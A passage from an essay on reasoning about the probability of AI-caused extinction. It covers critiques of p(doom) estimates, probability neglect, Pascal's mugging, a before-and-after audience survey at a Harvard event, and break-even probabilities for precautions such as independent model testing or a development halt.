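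Alexander looks for a missing premise that would justify going from "uncertain" to "fine". One is a low base rate, since no major invention has killed everyone, but that depends on treating AI as one more invention. Another is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. If aliens were approaching Earth, for example, they might be missionaries, scientists or uranium buyers. But anyone can lower the figure by inventing more harmless outcomes, and there is no reason to think the outcomes are equally likely. A third is that people should ignore a danger until somebody proves it. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the COVID pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

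He puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and says that someone with no information about a statement should give it a 50% chance of being true. But "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes little" can't all have a 50% chance, because at most one of them can be true, so ignorance alone is no more reason to choose 50% than 1%.

Alexander's summary also leaves out part of Cowen's case. Cowen thinks the long calm most Americans have lived in is ending anyway, so nobody can choose to keep the world as it is. He also argues that AI might help with other existential risks, and that a country that held back might leave the lead to China. This argument about the downsides of caution could be right even if the danger is real. But it requires some idea of how large the danger is, because benefits that justify a 1% risk of extinction might not justify a 30% risk.

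The history of printing is also weak evidence about particular failures. In *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI*, a commenter points out that engineers can predict that a certain reactor design might melt down even if they know little about the long-term effects of nuclear power. Cowen later told the podcaster Russ Roberts that the people worried about AI needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give the state more power (*My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, 2023). Asking for a better case is reasonable, as long as some possible case would satisfy the person asking.

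### Strange conclusions and strange people

Many people reject the argument because its conclusion sounds like science fiction. Most strange claims are false, so a strange claim should start with a low probability, but it is a mistake to stop checking there. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Rock is Strong*, retells Alexander's story of a night guard in a pillow shop who learns that every noise is the wind. If there is a noise every night and a robbery every 15 years, he will be right more than 99.9% of the time by always assuming it is the wind, but he will be useless because the shop employs him for the one night when he is wrong. Failed predictions of doom can mislead people in the same way. In an example from the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), a doctor who warns a patient before each increase in the dose of an untested drug will be wrong every time until the dose that does harm.

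Other people judge the argument by those who make it. Wennerberg thinks AI safety researchers fail to convince the public partly because they sound too calm. Most people who expected a 10% to 50% chance of extinction next year would be frantic, but Hubinger reported his estimate like trivia. Activists who have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates are plainly sincere, but Wennerberg says they seem to have been driven a little mad. Listeners who find calm people insincere and frantic people mad would not believe the warning however it was delivered, so its delivery is weak evidence of whether it is true.

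Self-interest is a better reason for doubt. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that when AI insiders warn of extinction, somebody is probably benefiting from the hype. The warnings can also distract people from present harms, such as a scam that used fake videos of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman.

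A person's motive for making a claim is a reason to discount their word. If a company's employees would warn of extinction whether or not they believed it, their warning is no evidence, and a listener should keep the estimate they had before hearing it, which need not be zero. Any reasons the employees gave are as good or bad as they would be from anyone else. People who call AI safe may also have money at stake.

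### Not following a clever argument

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on Slate Star Codex, Alexander also defends ignoring arguments one can't refute. He recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's revised account of ancient history and finding it obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, until the replies to them persuaded him again. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were just as convincing but contradicted one another. For example, Noah's flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in this field, and that he should believe the professors and ignore any further arguments, however good they sounded.

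A person can find an argument for doom convincing and still be right to raise their estimate of doom only slightly. Suppose a listener is convinced by 90% of arguments for true conclusions, but also by 60% of arguments for false ones. Being convinced then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so an estimate of 2% should rise to about 3%. If arguments for false conclusions convince the listener as often as arguments for true ones, the estimate shouldn't rise at all.

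Alexander thinks this habit protects most people from swindlers and extremists. Good doctors do something similar when they ignore exciting new studies, many of which are wrong, and wait for reviews of the evidence. But he admits that only people who take strange arguments seriously can discover that something everyone believes is false.

Distrusting clever arguments doesn't justify giving AI catastrophe a probability of zero, because AI experts disagree about it, whereas archaeologists reject Velikovsky. A person who distrusts their own judgment and defers to the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel should give it a 2% chance by 2050, and should be just as wary of clever arguments that AI is safe. This habit is easiest to defend in private individuals, who can reasonably decline to give up a career because of an essay they can't assess. A government has less excuse, because it can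 pay people to assess the essay.

### Fear that ignores the odds

People who accept an argument for doom can make the opposite mistake and give it too much weight. In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) describes how strong emotions make people focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget how likely it is. In an experiment he reports, people said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The table shows the median answers.

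| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the chance was 99 times as high, people paid 18 times as much in the money case but less than one and a half times as much in the shock case.

Sunstein then asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some considered a risk of 1 in a million and others a risk of 1 in 100,000. The tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment from $71 to $194 with a plain description of the cancer, and from $133 to $241 with a gruesome one. The students responded too little to the odds in both cases. The gruesome description seemed to make this worse, but the difference could be due to chance.

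A vivid story can make people overestimate a probability, but people can also know the correct figure and not use it in their decisions, which is called probability neglect. Asking them for a forecast won't reveal this mistake. Someone badly frightened by AI might demand the same precautions against a 0.1% chance of catastrophe as against a 10% chance, although a precaution justified at 10% could be very wasteful at 0.1%.

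Probability neglect can also make people too relaxed. Sunstein cites a study in which 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt if the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 50,000 trips, that adds up to more than 1%. People tend to sort risks into "safe" and "unsafe", and someone who has put AI under "safe" may ignore a 2% risk that would worry them in a medical operation.

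### Being unable to find the flaw

Failing to find a flaw in an argument, like failing to find a path to catastrophe, is weak evidence that none exists unless the search was likely to find one. Suppose 80% of long arguments about the future of AI contain a serious flaw, and a reader who spends one evening on a flawed argument has a 30% chance of finding the flaw. If the reader finds nothing, there is still a 74% chance that the argument is flawed. If a month of work with expert help raised the chance of finding a flaw to 90%, finding nothing would leave a 29% chance that the argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so these figures are not the chance that there is no danger.

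An audience at a talk has even less time, and may hear mostly one side. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what happened to opinions at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, including that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

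About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of the 89 didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

| How much they already knew about the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
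|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing about it before. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, so the change looks larger in the median than in the average. Only two of the experts moved, which is too few to show that the event made experts less worried.

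Newcomers may have changed their estimates most because people who knew the subject well had less to learn from the talk, or because newcomers were least able to spot a weak argument. But if hearing these arguments permanently raises people's estimates, those who had heard them before should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers, and they didn't. This comparison is weak because newcomers who choose to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may already be unusually worried. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, a tenth of this audience's median before the talk.

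The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending an hour thinking about extinction or wanting to agree with the speaker. There was no later survey, so nobody knows whether the change lasted a week. Soares was also testing the effect of his own talk. Kestin and Soares point out that people who changed their estimates tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that these people had updated their beliefs. But a persuasive false argument would make people more confident too. A better study would randomly assign people to hear Soares, a sceptic or a talk on another subject, and survey them again a month later.

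A second opinion doesn't always correct a one-sided first one. Sunstein describes an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi in which people received a high estimate of a risk from one source and a low estimate from another. They gave more weight to the high estimate, whether it came from government or industry. Someone who has heard a case for doom should therefore look for the best case against it and decide, before reading it, how much to trust each source.

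### Pascal's mugging

People can also give an argument too much weight because the stakes it describes are so large. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money the next day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would return ten times the contents, but a much smaller chance that he would return 2,000 times as much. As long as the probability Pascal assigns falls at least as fast as the promised sum rises, the mugger can't make the offer attractive by promising more.

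The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and would keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. With that number fixed, the mugger can make the promise as large as he likes. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up, and Pascal hands over the wallet. His mistake may have been to give the same probability to promises of every size.

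Some arguments about humanity's future have the same structure as Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub wants a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He can rely on the fact that humanity's future could be vast and that everyday actions have a minute chance of affecting it, so he doesn't need to claim magical powers. An appeal for money to prevent an AI catastrophe is open to the Pascal's mugging objection if it depends on a probability like one in a trillion and a future population in the trillions of trillions.

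The Pascal's mugging objection doesn't apply to a risk of several percent. A 5% chance of an event that kills 800 million people means 40 million expected deaths, without counting anyone not yet born. People also have experience with 5% chances, unlike chances of 1 in 10 quadrillion. Most people would reasonably refuse to board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing.

But even when the total risk is large, one person may have only a small chance of reducing it. A government considering rules that would cut the risk from 5% to 4% is far from Pascal's position, but a donor whose £100 has a one in a billion chance of preventing the catastrophe is closer to it. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* replies that work on these risks is not fundamentally different from voting, which people don't regard as a mugging although one vote rarely decides an election. That reply is fair for the donor, since a one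 in a billion chance of saving 800 million people is worth 0.8 lives in expectation. It becomes less convincing as the chance shrinks and more of the expected value has to come from future generations.

### Whether to state a number

Some critics think putting any percentage on doom is already a mistake. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government must be able to explain its reasons to the people whose freedom it limits. A ban on releasing AI models openly would place a heavy burden on some people, and officials couldn't justify it with a forecaster's intuition. Scientists can calculate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but there is no comparable theory for AI.

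Narayanan and Kapoor also estimate how hard it is to judge from a forecaster's record how well they assess small risks. They compare two hypothetical forecasters, one who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. Asking only about unlikely events would take far fewer forecasts, but still many. A forecaster who greatly exaggerates tiny risks could therefore have an excellent reputation.

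They conclude that forecasters' hunches about AI and extinction are no more credible than anyone else's. The tournament's participants beat the public on short-term questions, but nobody has shown that their skill extends to predicting extinction.

Harford asks what these forecasts are for. Some predictions are small talk, and others win attention or build a reputation. Even an accurate forecast can be useless. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who forecast world demand for computing power in the 1980s and 1990s. Their forecast might have been perfect, but they hadn't thought about whether the power would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a 10% chance of doom doesn't tell a government what to regulate.

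People who are very worried about AI make similar complaints. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* quotes him as saying that people who give the same number may expect completely different things to happen, and that a useful number must depend on what people do. He would rather ask for the smallest policy that would prevent extinction. Neel Nanda, another AI safety researcher, refuses to give his p(doom) because being asked for it implies that the number matters more than it does. Others in the discussion defend giving estimates, preferably as ranges and with separate figures for different policies. "Unlikely" can mean 2% to one person and 30% to another, and people can check numbers for consistency in a way they can't check adjectives. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that numerical forecasts of AI progress let the public see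 who is usually right.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that institutions often act without a probability estimate. Governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on how likely the next one is. They can fund several approaches, start with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and wait for visible milestones before spending more. This is sensible advice, but they still have to decide how much to spend and which milestones matter, and those decisions depend on how likely the danger seems.

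The essay also argues that the danger from AI is too poorly understood to have a probability. If so, the charge of probability neglect loses its force, because Sunstein accepts that people may reasonably focus on the worst case when they can't assign probabilities. Critics can't easily claim both that the risk has no probability and that worried people are ignoring how small that probability is.

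Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They think restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they want governments to reject them. Aryeh Englander replied in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should also work well if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom. This is a defensible choice about which mistake to prefer, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. They also have some idea of what a low number would be. When a US official called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they wrote that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a figure of roughly 0.015%.

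### The break-even probability

A decision usually needs less than an exact probability. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe, C the cost of a precaution and r the share of the risk that the precaution removes. If the probability of catastrophe without the precaution is p, the expected benefit is p × r × L, and the precaution pays for itself when

p > C / (r × L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Suppose the catastrophe kills 800 million people before the end of 2050 and a government values each life at $1 million. Then L is $800 trillion. The costs and effects in the table are invented.

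| Precaution | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests of the strongest models | $200 billion | 5% | 0.5% |
| A delay in building more capable ones | $4 trillion | 20% | 2.5% |
| A worldwide halt until 2050 | $40 trillion | 50% | 10% |

Forecasts of the probability of such a catastrophe by 2050 ranged from the tournament superforecasters' 0.73% to the AI models' 6%. The tests are worth their cost at any probability in that range, and would be even at a tenth of the highest forecast. The halt is not worth its cost at any probability in the range. The government can therefore decide on both without settling which forecast is right. Only the decision about the delay depends on that.

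A government that turned down the tests but accepted the other figures in the table would be acting as if the risk were below 0.5%, even if it never stated a number. Another government might turn them down because it believes they don't work or objects to them on principle. We can therefore infer a limit on the probability from a government's choice only if we also know its beliefs about costs and effects. Asking which of these assumptions it rejects is a good way to locate the disagreement.

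The value placed on the loss matters as much as the probability. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the loss would be ten times as large and each break-even probability would be a tenth as high. The halt would then be worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe were above 1%. The tournament's superforecasters and AI experts were on opposite sides of 1% for extinction from AI by 2100, so the case for a long halt could depend on which group is right. Someone who also counts trillions of future people can push the break-even probability as close to zero as they like. As in Pascal's mugging, a large enough loss would then justify action even if it were extremely unlikely.

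The most doubtful number may be r. If one country halted and the others carried on, the halt might remove only 5% of the risk. At the same cost, it would then break even only if the first catastrophe were certain. If the halt let less careful developers take the lead and so raised the risk, it would not be justified however likely the catastrophe was. Cowen doubts that countries would cooperate, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to backfire, so their strongest objections to a halt would still apply even if everyone agreed that the risk was 10%. Someone who doesn't believe the argument for doom but can't refute it can still support the tests if they think the risk is above 0.5% and the tests would work.
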